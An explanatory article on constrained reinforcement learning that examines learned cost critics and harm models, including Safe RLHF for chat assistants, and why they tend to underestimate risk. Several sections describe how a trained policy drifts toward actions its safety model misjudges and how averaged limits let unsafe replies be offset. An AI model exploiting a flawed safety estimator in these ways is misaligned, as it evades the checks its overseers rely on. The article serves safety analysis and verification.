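# Verifying learned safety cost estimators in constrained reinforcement learning

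## What is a separately learned cost estimator, and what is there to verify?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. At each step the system observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how well the task is going. A training algorithm then adjusts the policy, the rule (usually a neural network) the system uses to choose actions, to increase the total reward. Because the system learns by trying things, it will sometimes try harmful ones. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of simulated test environments, gives the example of a factory robot arm that flails at random early in training, close to people it could hit.

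Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second number. Alongside the reward the system receives a cost, which records harm or a broken safety rule, and training has to keep that cost under a limit. The standard mathematical form is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probabilities with which an action leads from one state to the next, and a reward function. The constrained version adds a cost function and a cost limit:

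$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d$$

Here π is the policy, J_R(π) is its expected total reward over a run, J_C(π) is its expected total cost over a run, and d is the limit. "Expected" means averaged over everything random in the run, such as the starting position. Many versions also discount, so a cost far in the future counts for less than one now. A task can have several costs, each with its own limit. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei), the technical paper behind Safety Gym, proposed this formulation as the common formalism for the field, with d picked by a human designer.

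### Cost critics and cost models

*Progress Constraints for Reinforcement Learning in Behavior Trees* (2026) simulates a warehouse robot that has to pick up and deliver items without hitting a moving forklift. The robot isn't given a model of how the forklift moves. A simple cost for such a robot is 1 whenever it hits something. *Learning Fast, Tool aware Collision Avoidance for Collaborative Robots* (2025) uses a similar cost for a robot that works near people, with a value of 1.0 if the robot's body collides.

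The simulator can output that cost at every step, but not the future cost. A robot that swings into an aisle at full speed incurs zero cost at that moment but may collide with something two seconds later. Developers therefore train a cost critic, a function that predicts the future cost of taking a given action in a given state. *Safety Modulation* (2025) builds its critic like the function that reinforcement learning already uses to predict future reward, but with costs in place of rewards.

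A chat assistant poses a different problem, because no sensor detects a harmful answer. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had people label and rank answers for harm, then used those judgements to train a cost model, a function that scores how harmful an output is. Outputs that score above zero are classed as harmful. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to become a serial killer, and a detailed answer ranks as both more helpful and more harmful than a refusal.

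"Cost estimator" covers both cost models and cost critics, and one system can contain both. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses a cost model to score the finished reply and a cost critic to assign a cost value to each partial reply. If the cost model is wrong, the critic learns to predict the wrong number.

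### How an error in the estimate becomes an error in training

The training algorithm does not know J_C(π). It works from an estimate, written here with a hat, and the usual way to enforce the limit is the Lagrangian method:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\; J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\bigl(\hat J_C(\pi)-d\bigr)$$

The Lagrange multiplier λ is the penalty, in units of reward, for each unit of cost. The algorithm alternates between changing the policy to increase the whole expression and changing λ according to the bracket. While estimated cost exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive and λ rises, so the penalty for unsafe behaviour grows. Once estimated cost drops below the limit, λ falls, but never below zero. OpenAI explains this with the example of a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. The designer picks the acceptable collision rate, and training raises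 the fine until the car meets it.

Suppose the limit is 25, the policy's true average cost is 30, and the estimate is 20. The bracket is then 20 − 25 = −5, so λ falls at every update and the penalty shrinks, even though the policy exceeds the limit by 5. With a correct estimate, the bracket would have been 30 − 25 = +5 and λ would have risen. The training record would look normal, because the estimated cost is below the limit and reward is rising.

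The estimator's error also affects the policy update, which relies on the estimator to distinguish high-cost actions from low-cost ones. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) explain that when the critic underestimates cost, a high-reward action that violates the constraint looks safe, and the policy selects it. In a simulator that reports every collision, a developer can set λ from measured totals, so the critic's error affects only the policy update. The chat assistant has no such measurement, and Dai and colleagues update λ from a moving average of the cost model's scores. The same model therefore guides the policy and provides the only ongoing measure of whether that guidance works.

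This matters because the method's effectiveness depends crucially on the multiplier λ, according to Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025). *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) notes that a system may break its limits during learning while λ is too small.

### What separation gives, and what it does not

A designer could instead subtract a fixed penalty for harm from the reward. Ray and colleagues object that nobody can check in advance which penalty produces the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the system learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the system may learn nothing. A limit specifies the outcome directly, such as an average of at most 25 unsafe steps per run, so an outsider can dispute it and compare it with measurements. Ray and colleagues also conjecture that a separate cost function carries over better from task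 to task, since a rule against striking a human applies whatever the robot is building.

An experiment by Dai and colleagues provides some support. They compared their adaptive multiplier with seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. The extreme weights reduced helpfulness or harmlessness, and the moderate ones (1 and 2) still did worse than the multiplier. This is only one comparison, run by the developers of the winning method and judged by the language model GPT-4.

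There is also a case for putting a penalty in the reward instead of keeping cost separate. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (2023) relays an argument that such a penalty can be effective, and that constrained methods handle only limited types of constraint and do not work with every family of learning algorithm. It also points out that the Lagrangian method resembles a penalty anyway. The main advantage of keeping cost separate is probably that people can inspect a stated limit and a distinct cost figure.

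Learning the cost estimator separately does not make it independent of the reward estimator. In Dai and colleagues' system, the reward model and the cost model learn from the same questions and answers, with different labels, and both start from the same pretrained language model, LLaMA-7B. The controller in *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) shares even more, because its reward critic and safety critic both take their input from one encoder, a network that compresses the state into a smaller set of features. If the encoder loses a feature that signals danger, neither critic can use it.

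Using separate networks from separate developers would help less than one might hope, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company and between more accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that mistakes grow more similar as capability rises. Neither paper compared a reward model with its cost model, and answering exam questions is very different from judging harm, so the percentages do not carry over. Still, having a separate safety model is weak evidence that it will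 catch the reward model's mistakes until someone shows that the two fail on different cases. The dangerous case is a harmful answer in an unfamiliar form that neither model learned to recognise, because the policy then receives a high reward and no penalty.

### Three gaps between a low estimate and a safe system

Suppose a developer reports that estimated cost is below the limit. Let H(π) stand for the real harm in an average run, in the same units as cost. Then, simply by adding and subtracting terms,

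$$H-d=(H-J_C)+(J_C-\hat J_C)+(\hat J_C-d)$$

The developer's report concerns only the last bracket. H − J_C is the specification gap, the difference between real harm and the cost signal. J_C − Ĵ_C is the estimation gap, the difference between the signal's true expected value and the learned estimate. No bracket represents the averaging gap, between an average limit and the safety of each case, because every quantity in the line except d is already an average.

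Safety Gym illustrates the specification gap. The easier constrained version of its navigation task includes a vase, which represents a fragile object, but Ray and colleagues attach no cost to hitting it. A perfect cost critic would correctly predict zero cost from the vase even for a robot that smashes it in every run. In a real warehouse, the same omission would be an oversight. A cost for collisions of the robot's body does not cover a blade in its gripper, and *Learning Fast, Tool aware Collision Avoidance for Collaborative Robots* adds a separate constraint for the region around the tool. An on-off cost also assigns the same value, 1, to a graze and a crushed hand. For the chat assistant in Dai and colleagues' work, people checked single question-and-answer pairs against 14 categories of harm, so the resulting signal does not capture harm that builds up over a long conversation.

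Sceptics of constrained reinforcement learning mainly object that someone still has to specify the cost function, so the method only moves the problem of specifying what people want. Ray and colleagues reply that developers can learn cost functions from human data, just as they learn reward functions. That is true, but learning introduces more errors of its own, even as it reduces the omissions people make when writing cost functions by hand.

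Those errors are part of the estimation gap, and a simulator makes them measurable for a cost critic. For two established training algorithms, Gao and colleagues ran the current policy for 1,000 episodes, averaged the discounted cost, and compared that average with the critic's estimate. The critics consistently and significantly underestimated the cost in several environments. A cost model's scores are compared with human judgement instead, and they can also be too high. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) argues that a model trained on rankings can score a safe answer above zero, which marks it as unsafe, merely because it ranks as slightly more harmful than another safe answer, and constructs a toy example with five responses. The training objective of Dai and colleagues also contains a term that pushes the scores of answers labelled "safe" below zero, so the toy example doesn't show how often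 this error occurs in practice.

The averaging gap would remain even if the cost signal and the estimate were perfect. Ray and colleagues ran experiments with 1,000 steps per run, a cost of 1 per unsafe step, and a limit of 25 on the average cost per run. A robot meets that limit if it spends 25 steps of every run in a danger zone, or if it completes 39 runs with no unsafe steps and a fortieth in which every step is unsafe.

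Averaging is a bigger problem in chat, because costs can be negative and safe replies can therefore offset unsafe ones. Peng and colleagues call this "safety compensation". In their example, two replies with costs of −10 and +5 average −2.5, which satisfies a limit of zero even though the second reply is unsafe. They also produced the effect in training, starting with a language model whose average cost already met the limit although nearly half of its replies were unsafe. More training under the average limit did not make the model safer, but training that penalised only positive costs reduced the number of unsafe replies.

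Dai and colleagues first applied their constraint to every reply, then relaxed it to an average because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee anything about all possible replies. In their second and third rounds of training, they set the limit at −3 instead of zero. The lower limit makes it harder for low-cost replies to offset high-cost ones, but they still can. For example, costs of −12 and +5 average −3.5, which meets the limit.

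Stricter formulations require the constraint to hold at every time step, as in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), or limit the average cost over the worst fraction of runs. Neither approach addresses the other two gaps. Peng and colleagues' penalty still takes its costs from the cost model, so a harmful reply that the model scores at −1 adds nothing to the penalty.

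### Checking the estimator and checking the policy

Verifying the estimator means checking whether its predictions match the costs that occur. Checking whether the trained policy stays within the cost limit is a separate test, and passing either test does not guarantee passing the other.

A policy can be unsafe even when the cost estimator is accurate, because the training algorithm itself may fail to keep cost within the limit. According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, Constrained Policy Optimization guarantees in theory that each update nearly satisfies the constraint. But when Ray and colleagues ran it on 18 Safety Gym environments, its cost above the limit averaged 59 percent of an unconstrained algorithm's excess, compared with about 2 to 3 percent for two Lagrangian methods. They attribute the failure to approximation errors, which could be in the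 learned critic or in the algorithm's simplified update step, so a reviewer cannot tell from a missed limit alone which part is at fault. For the chat assistant, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, even when measured by the cost model's own scores.

A policy can also be safe when its critic is wrong. A critic that exaggerates every danger may produce an overly cautious robot that never hits anything. The robot would look safe in rollouts, which are observed runs of the policy, but the critic's estimates would still be useless for comparing the risk of two routes.

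Changes to the policy also affect the two kinds of estimator differently. A cost critic predicts future cost under a particular policy, so when training changes the policy, the correct answer changes too, and a check done on an earlier policy may no longer apply. For a cost model, the correct answer (whether people would judge a reply harmful) stays the same, but a new policy may write replies unlike any in the test set.

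How much separate scrutiny the estimator needs depends on what the developer does with it after training. If the developer discards it, only the policy can cause harm, so verification should rely mostly on direct tests of the policy. Other designs keep using the estimator. *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) describes safety layers that overwrite a proposed action when the critic rates it as unsafe. If the critic underestimates an unsafe action's cost and rates it as safe, the layer lets the action through. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model's weights unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates text.

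## What does a cost critic's number mean?

Suppose a safety layer blocks every action that its critic scores above 0.2. Whether 0.2 is a sensible cut-off depends on what the score measures. Some critics estimate an amount of cost and others a probability, and for some only the sign of the score matters.

The training target determines what a cost critic's number means. Developers record transitions, each made up of a state, an action, the cost at that step and the next state. For every transition, they compute a target from the cost and the critic's current estimate for the next state, then adjust the network to bring its output closer to that target. Over many repetitions, a failure comes to affect the estimates for the states that led to it. With a different target, the same network trained on the same data would estimate a different quantity.

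### Discounted sum of future costs

The most common target is

$$c+\gamma\,Q(\text{next})$$

Here c is the cost of the current step, Q(next) is the critic's estimate for the next state and action, and γ is the discount factor, a number just below 1. A critic that fits this target perfectly outputs the expected value of c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …, in the same unit as the cost, such as collisions or unsafe steps.

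The discount makes this number hard to compare with an ordinary cost limit. Ray and colleagues' experiments used a limit of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step run. A robot that takes 25 unsafe steps, spread evenly over the run, has a discounted sum of about 2.5 when γ is 0.99. Comparing 2.5 directly with 25 would make the robot seem ten times safer than it is. The critic's output is also an average, so, like the limit, it can't distinguish frequent small violations from rare large ones.

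### Discounted probability of failure

Sometimes the only question is whether the robot fails at all. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained what they call a safety critic on a signal that is 1 if the robot has fallen or dropped an object and 0 otherwise. The target is

$$c+\gamma(1-c)\,Q(\text{next})$$

The factor (1 − c) stops the count at the first failure. The target is 1 if c is 1, regardless of what happens later, and γ times the next estimate if c is 0. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) uses the same target and notes that the output equals the true probability of a future violation if γ is 1 and every run ends at its first violation.

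When the discount factor γ is below 1, the critic's correct output is smaller than the chance of failure. If a robot is certain to fail in 200 steps and γ is 0.99, the correct output is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13, although the chance of failure is 100 percent. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the matching result for safe arrival in deterministic runs. If arrival is certain after N steps, its value is 1 without discounting and γᴺ with it.

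Discounting can also reverse how two actions rank by probability of failure. Suppose one action leads to certain failure in 200 steps, and another carries a 20 percent chance of immediate failure and no danger afterwards. Their scores are 0.13 and 0.20, so a safety layer with a cut-off of 0.15 would allow the first action and block the second. This can be reasonable, since 200 steps may leave time to change course. But it depends on a judgement about urgency that readers can't see when the score is presented as a probability.

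The discounted score has an exact meaning if we treat γ as the probability that a run continues at each step, as Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026) do in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*. A critic with γ = 0.99 then gives the probability of failing before a random stop that has a 1 percent chance of coming at each step. Such runs last 100 steps on average. If the real robot works for 10,000 steps at a time, the score does not give its probability of failing during a full run.

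A score can also give a bound on time. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a lower bound on the expected number of steps to failure from a critic trained with a reward of 1 per safe step and a large penalty for failure. The same algebra gives a bound of log q / log γ steps for a discounted failure score q. For q = 0.13 and γ = 0.99, that is about 200 steps. The bound holds only if the score is right. If the critic outputs 0.05 when the correct score is 0.13, the formula gives almost 300 steps instead of about 200.

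### Hazard critics

A hazard critic predicts the worst future violation instead of a total. The idea comes from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory that identifies the states from which a controller can avoid a forbidden region forever. It starts from a function h(s) that is positive when state s violates the constraint and zero or negative otherwise. If h measures how far, in metres, the robot has intruded into a forbidden zone, the ideal hazard value is the depth of the deepest future intrusion, also in metres.

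Without a discount, repeated updates may fail to settle on a single answer. Developers therefore use the target

$$(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\max\{h(s),\,V(\text{next})\}$$

where V(next) is the estimated hazard of the next state. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, train their system, FOCAL, this way from recorded data. They have no distances to work with, only costs, so they set h to −1 when the cost is zero and to 25 when it is positive. An output of 12 therefore doesn't indicate a violation half as bad as one of 25. FOCAL classifies a state as feasible if the estimate is zero or below and infeasible if it is above zero.

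Even the sign of the value depends on the discount factor. Under this target, an unavoidable violation n steps ahead gives a state a value of 26γⁿ − 1. With γ = 0.99, the value at 200 steps is about 2.5, so the state correctly counts as unsafe. At 325 steps the value drops below zero, and the state counts as safe even though the violation is still unavoidable. If the developers had chosen 1 instead of 25, this would have happened at 69 steps. The 25 therefore determines how far ahead the sign can detect a violation, although it looks like a measure of harm.

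In both Keswani et al. and Rao et al., the exact safe-or-unsafe interpretation depends on taking the limit as γ approaches 1. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) argues that some discounted versions achieve convergence by changing the value's original meaning, and proposes an update that preserves the boundary between safe and unsafe.

Randomness causes a separate difficulty. According to the survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), reachability values are rigorously defined only for deterministic systems or for disturbances with known bounds. In a random system, training on squared error averages over the possible next states. Suppose the next state is a violation with probability p and otherwise free of all future danger. With FOCAL's values of h and γ = 0.99, the average is 25.74p − 1, which is negative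 whenever p is below about 3.9 percent, so a state with a 3 percent chance of a violation at the next step would count as safe.

### Probability of staying safe for the next H steps

A developer can avoid the discount by using a fixed time window. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) did this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* for a simulated four-legged robot, which may scuff a foot but not fall until several steps later. They labelled each state in recorded runs 1 if no failure ended the run within the next H steps and 0 otherwise, then trained a network to predict the label. The horizon is called "receding" because the window moves forward with the robot.

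In principle this is the easiest output to check, by counting how many of the states that score 0.9 are followed by H safe steps. But several training choices pull the score away from that frequency. Only 20 percent of the examples in each training batch are safe, so that the network can still recognize falls once they become rare. If 95 percent of states in ordinary runs were safe, this sampling alone would turn a true 95 percent chance of safety into a score of about 0.20. Unsafe examples also get less weight the further off the failure is, which raises the score. The system then trains five networks and in effect averages the two lowest outputs. The result may work well for deciding when to intervene, but a score of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90 percent chance of H safe steps.

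The labels can also be unreliable when a recording ends within H steps of a state. If it stops three steps after the state, for example, nobody knows whether the robot would have fallen on the fourth. *Arrive and Survive* (2026), which trains a different critic from failure signals, counts windows without an observed failure as survived and lists this cut-off problem among its limitations. An H-step critic trained that way would overstate safety for states near the end of a recording.

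Ju and colleagues connect their critic to a shield that changes each action as little as possible while keeping predicted safety from falling too fast. Working entirely in simulation, they trained on flat ground, then tested on flat and uneven ground with noisy actions and with pushes twice as strong as in training. The shielded robot generally completed more runs than a robot with no shield or one with a shield that looks only one step ahead.

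They also compared the critic with SafeFall, an existing fall predictor, under the stronger pushes:

| | New critic, flat | SafeFall, flat | New critic, uneven | SafeFall, uneven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe episodes predicted safe | 8% | 17% | 18% | 25% |
| Safe episodes predicted unsafe | 7% | 2% | 6% | 1% |
| Average warning before failure | 30 steps | 12 steps | 25 steps | 17 steps |

The new critic misses fewer failures and warns earlier, but it raises more false alarms. Ju and colleagues report error rates of 8 and 7 percent, and also an accuracy of only 62 percent on flat ground. By their definitions, those error rates would mean an accuracy of at least 92 percent, so one of these figures must measure something else.

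The length of the window is also unclear. The list of settings gives H as 5 steps (a tenth of a second), but in a comparison of 1, 10, 25 and 50 steps, 25 steps (half a second) gave the best compromise. The one-step critic missed failures that build up slowly, and the 50-step critic tended to be too cautious. The critic's number in the main results could be a probability over either 5 or 25 steps. The average warning on flat ground was 30 steps, longer than either window, so at least some alarms came while the training label for that state would still have been "safe".

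How much the choice of critic matters is easiest to see from a single case. Let a collision be unavoidable in exactly 200 steps, with a cost of 1, no cost before it, and a run that ends on impact. With γ = 0.99, perfect critics would output:

| Critic | Output | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum of costs | 0.13 | 0.13 units of cost |
| Discounted failure probability | 0.13 | low risk |
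| Hazard critic, h of −1 or 25 | 2.5 | unsafe |
| Probability of 25 safe steps | 1 | safe |

### Relative to which policy?

Each of these numbers is also based on an assumption about how the robot will act from now on. For example, a driver 50 metres from a wall is in far less danger if she brakes than if she never does.

Many critics estimate cost on the assumption that the agent will keep following its current policy. In Recovery RL, the robot follows its task policy until the critic's score exceeds a threshold, and then a recovery policy takes over. Thananjeyan and colleagues train the critic on this combination because the task policy never runs without the recovery policy. The score therefore estimates the risk when the recovery policy is available to take over. If a developer later removes the recovery policy, the old scores no longer apply.

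Other critics reflect the policy that gathered the data. Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *MESA*, start from datasets that consist largely of violations, so their critic at first overestimates the danger of a more careful policy. They regard this as useful, because the estimates start out cautious and adjust as the new policy gathers experience. Srinivasan and colleagues tried to avoid the same effect. If the data include a reckless early policy, even a cautious action looks dangerous, because reckless actions followed it in the data. They therefore train the critic on runs in which it already filters the actions. Conversely, a critic trained on careful human operators would underestimate the danger of a reckless policy.

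Hazard critics often estimate the hazard under the safest possible policy. Keswani and colleagues define the ideal hazard value as a minimum over all policies, so "feasible" means that some policy avoids every future violation, though the trained policy may not. In Rao and colleagues' formulation, the states from which a given policy stays safe are a subset of those from which some policy can stay safe. In practice, Keswani and colleagues restrict the minimum to actions like those in their dataset, because a minimum over untried actions would make the hazard look too small.

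A value for the safest policy has the advantage that it doesn't become outdated when training changes the robot's own policy, but it does when the robot's physical condition changes. Luo and colleagues mention falling battery voltage and worn actuators, which can turn a manoeuvre that used to avoid a wall into one that hits it.

### EigenSafe: scoring the decay of safety

Jang, Park and colleagues (2025) argue in *EigenSafe* that hazard values and barrier scores are the wrong quantity for robots subject to noise. (A control barrier function gives each state a safety score and limits how fast actions may lower it.) These values and scores measure a safety margin, which may not reflect the probability of failure. For example, two states can have the same worst case, such as a 10-centimetre intrusion, even though one leads to it in half of runs and the other in one run in a thousand. Jang and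 colleagues say this mismatch makes the scores inconsistent and often too cautious.

The probability of never failing is a poor replacement in most noisy systems, because it is zero from every state and so can't rank them. For example, a robot with a 0.1 percent chance of failure per step has a 37 percent chance of surviving 1,000 steps and about a 0.005 percent chance of surviving 10,000.

EigenSafe instead describes how the probability of survival shrinks. Let Z_t(s) be the probability of still being safe after t steps from state s. To get Z for one more step, average Z over the possible next states, counting failed states as zero. That averaging is a linear operation, and each further step applies it again. Over long periods one pattern dominates:

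$$Z_t(s)\approx k\,\phi(s)\,\rho^{\,t}$$

The dominant eigenvalue ρ is the share of survival probability that remains after each step, and it is the same for every starting state. The dominant eigenfunction φ scores individual states, and k is a constant. In a small grid world where the robot sometimes moves in an unintended direction, Jang and colleagues plot survival from three starting cells. The curves differ at first, but on a logarithmic scale they eventually have the same slope, which gives ρ.

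To guide a robot, the score must also depend on the action, so the network learns a version ψ that takes a state and an action. For each recorded transition, training penalises the squared difference between ψ at the next step and ρ times ψ now, with ψ set to zero after a failure. A second term keeps the highest score at 1, since otherwise ψ = 0 everywhere would satisfy the equation. Other functions also satisfy it, but applying it repeatedly makes the dominant one outgrow them, as in power iteration, a classical method for finding eigenvalues. The safety score needs no discount factor.

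The output still isn't a probability. If one action scores 0.8 and another 0.4, survival to a distant time is about twice as likely after the first, but the probabilities could be 80 and 40 percent or 2 and 1 percent. The training doesn't supply k, and the formula holds only for long periods. It also requires that the robot can get from any part of the safe region to any other and doesn't become locked into a rigid cycle. The authors expect noise to ensure this in practice. Small errors in ρ grow quickly because ρ is multiplied by itself at each step. Over 1,000 steps, 0.999 compounds to 37 percent and 0.998 to 14 percent.

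Jang and colleagues tested the critic in four simulated tasks, including a lunar lander and a four-legged robot that balances a ball on its back. They compared EigenSafe with an unconstrained algorithm and two safe ones, one of which they had to adapt from a somewhat different problem. In all four tasks, EigenSafe achieved a better balance between reward and the number of steps before failure than the other algorithms.

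In a later experiment, the critic ranked actions for a real robot arm that lifts a bowl of almonds and pours them into a pan. The data contained 150 successful demonstrations and 203 failures. At each step, the arm's policy proposed 50 actions for the critic to rank. In 20 trials per setting, choosing higher-ranked actions generally led to more safe and successful runs, but the top-ranked action did worse than its rank suggested, and the tenth-ranked action worked best. The paper's explanation is that the score is unreliable for unfamiliar actions. In one failed run without filtering, the score dropped when the arm's grasp was shaky, before any almonds spilled.

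These results are good support for using EigenSafe to choose actions, but weaker support for the paper's motivating claim, because neither experiment compares predicted survival with measured survival. Jang and colleagues also acknowledge that the critic, like other learned critics, may overestimate safety while the policy is still changing.

### What a developer must state

A checkable claim about the warehouse robot might be that the undiscounted probability of its body touching a person within 3,000 steps (one minute) is at most 1 percent. This claim assumes that the robot runs the released policy with the emergency stop active and starts at a position drawn at random from the whole loading bay.

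The unit in that claim is a probability of contact. For a sum of costs, the developer would need to say what one unit of cost stands for. For a hazard critic, the developer would need to say how h assigns its values, since a reviewer can't otherwise interpret even the sign. The developer would also need to state the horizon and the discount together. If the critic discounts, a reviewer has to discount the measured costs at the same rate before comparing them. The policy includes the exact version of the trained network and every filter and backup that can change an action.

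Starting states are easy to overlook. Suppose 90 percent of the robot's runs begin in an open aisle, where the risk of contact is 0.1 percent, and 10 percent begin beside a forklift, where it is 20 percent. The average risk is then about 2.1 percent. A developer who tests only from the open aisle will report 0.1 percent, which understates the average even though the critic may be perfectly accurate for every state tested.

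## Why do learned critics tend to report too little risk?

A critic's estimate can be wrong even when the developer has stated the unit, horizon, policy and starting states exactly. In practice, critics tend to underestimate cost, so their errors cancel less than they would if overestimates were equally common. This happens largely because training uses the critic to find low-cost actions. An action can have a low estimate because it is safe or because the critic is wrong, and the training algorithm can't distinguish the two cases.

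### The lowest of several noisy estimates

Suppose three actions each have a true cost of 10. The critic's estimate for each one contains an independent random error, uniform between −2 and +2. Each estimate is right on average, but a policy that picks the action with the lowest estimate will usually pick one with a negative error. On average, n such estimates divide the range from 8 to 12 into n + 1 equal parts, so the expected lowest estimate is

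$$8+\frac{4}{n+1}$$

For three actions that is 9, and for ten it is about 8.4. The true cost of the chosen action is still 10.

The general rule, for errors ε that average zero, is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\min_a\,(Q(a)+\varepsilon_a)\bigr]\;\le\;\min_a Q(a)$$

On average, the lowest estimate is no higher than the true lowest cost, because it can never exceed the estimate for the truly best action, which is right on average. The size of the bias depends on how close the actions' true costs are. If the best action costs 10 and the other two cost 15 instead of 10, errors of at most 2 can't make them look best, and the bias disappears.

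In ordinary reinforcement learning, the same effect makes reward estimates too high, as Thrun and Schwartz described in 1993. Constrained training has both problems. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) point out that the Lagrangian objective favours overestimated reward and underestimated cost. The same selection can affect a chat assistant trained against a learned cost model.

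Errors in cost estimates do more damage than errors in reward estimates. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* that a reward critic can be far off and still be useful if it ranks the actions correctly, whereas training compares the cost estimate with a fixed limit. If every reward estimate is 5 too high, the best action still ranks first, but a cost estimate that is 5 too low can make a policy appear to meet the limit when it exceeds it.

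Most robots don't choose from a short list of actions, so there is no literal minimum. Their policies shift gradually towards whatever the critic rates as cheaper. Gao and colleagues adapt an argument from TD3, an algorithm for training reward critics, to this case. Start from one policy and take two small steps of equal size. One step follows the true cost Q and leads to policy π. The other follows the critic's estimate (written with a hat) and leads to π̂. Then, on average,

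$$\hat Q(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\hat Q(\pi)\;\le\;Q(\pi)\;\le\;Q(\hat\pi)$$

The first and last inequalities hold because each step minimizes its own version of the cost. The middle one assumes that the critic isn't already too high for π. The argument therefore doesn't prove that every critic ends up too low, since one that starts out far too high may stay that way. It also applies only when the policy is being trained to reduce cost. While the multiplier λ is zero, the cost critic doesn't affect the policy, so training doesn't favour actions whose cost the critic underestimates. It starts to favour them once λ rises above zero and the constraint takes effect.

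### How the error spreads

A critic's training targets are computed from its own estimates, so an error at one state spreads to the states before it. If the critic underestimates the next state by 1 and γ is 0.99, the target for the current state is 0.99 too low. If the policy there again picks the lowest of three noisy estimates, that adds another error of 1, and the shortfall grows to 1.99. After ten such decisions it is about 9.6. Assuming a new error of 1 at every step is pessimistic, because more data would shrink the errors, but even small errors can add up to a large bias.

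The policy also starts to choose worse actions. Suppose one action has a true cost of 10 and another has a true cost of 12, and their estimates have the same errors of up to 2. The second action has the lower estimated cost one time in eight. If the second action also earns extra reward worth one unit of cost at the current penalty, the policy prefers it 28 percent of the time.

Overestimates spread less than underestimates because, as Gao and colleagues note, the policy tends to avoid actions with high cost estimates, so those estimates seldom enter a target. However, an avoided action produces no new data, so an overestimate can last a long time. Training by trial and error does correct underestimates, because the policy favors the underestimated actions and the critic learns from the accidents that result.

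### Rare failures and missing actions

Serious failures are rare, which makes the selection bias worse. Suppose an action fails on average once in 1,000 attempts and the data contain 500 attempts at it. The data have a 61 percent chance of containing no failures, in which case a critic that fits them perfectly estimates the action's cost as zero. With three such actions, the chance that at least one has no recorded failures is 94 percent, and a policy that minimizes estimated cost will then choose an action whose risk the critic has missed.

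*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) acknowledges that a robot whose only safety information is a failure signal must fail a few times during training. Li and colleagues warn that their method can't control the cost of exploration while the critic is unreliable, especially early in training.

The problem is worse in offline reinforcement learning, where the policy learns from a fixed set of recordings. Suppose the recordings of a warehouse vehicle contain no sharp turns with a full load. The critic still estimates the cost of that action by extrapolating from other turns and loads. If the estimate is too low, the policy moves towards sharp turns with a full load, and no new experience will correct the error. Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, therefore train their policy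 to stay close to the behaviour in the recordings.

Off-policy algorithms fall in between because they gather new data but also reuse records from earlier policies, which behaved differently. Wu and colleagues tested one, SAC-Lag, on two example tasks and compared its cost estimates with the average discounted cost of 100 episodes. The estimates were far too low, and the policy did poorly at staying within its cost limit.

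### What the MICE experiments measured

The bias doesn't depend on old data. Gao and colleagues ran their 1,000-episode comparison on Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) and PID Lagrangian, a method that also adjusts λ according to how fast the cost is changing. Both methods learn from fresh runs of the current policy, yet their critics' estimates were consistently too low during training.

The comparison shows that the estimates were low, but not why. Selection is one explanation. Another is that a new network's outputs start at arbitrary values, often near zero, and have to rise to reach a high true cost. In a high-cost region, a random starting value is likely to be below the true one, according to an appendix to the same paper. Some of the gap may therefore shrink with more training.

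Their remedy is MICE, short for Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation. It adds an artificial cost near places where the robot has already been unsafe:

1. After each round of runs, the algorithm stores the states in which the robot incurred a cost, in compressed form.
2. For each new state, it finds the ten nearest stored states. Each contributes ξ/(l² + ξ) to a total, where l is the distance and ξ is 0.001. An identical state contributes 1, and a state at distance 0.1 contributes about 0.09. The square root of the total, after rescaling, is the intrinsic cost c_I.
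3. The critic's target becomes c + βc_I + γQ(next), where β sets the weight of the artificial cost.
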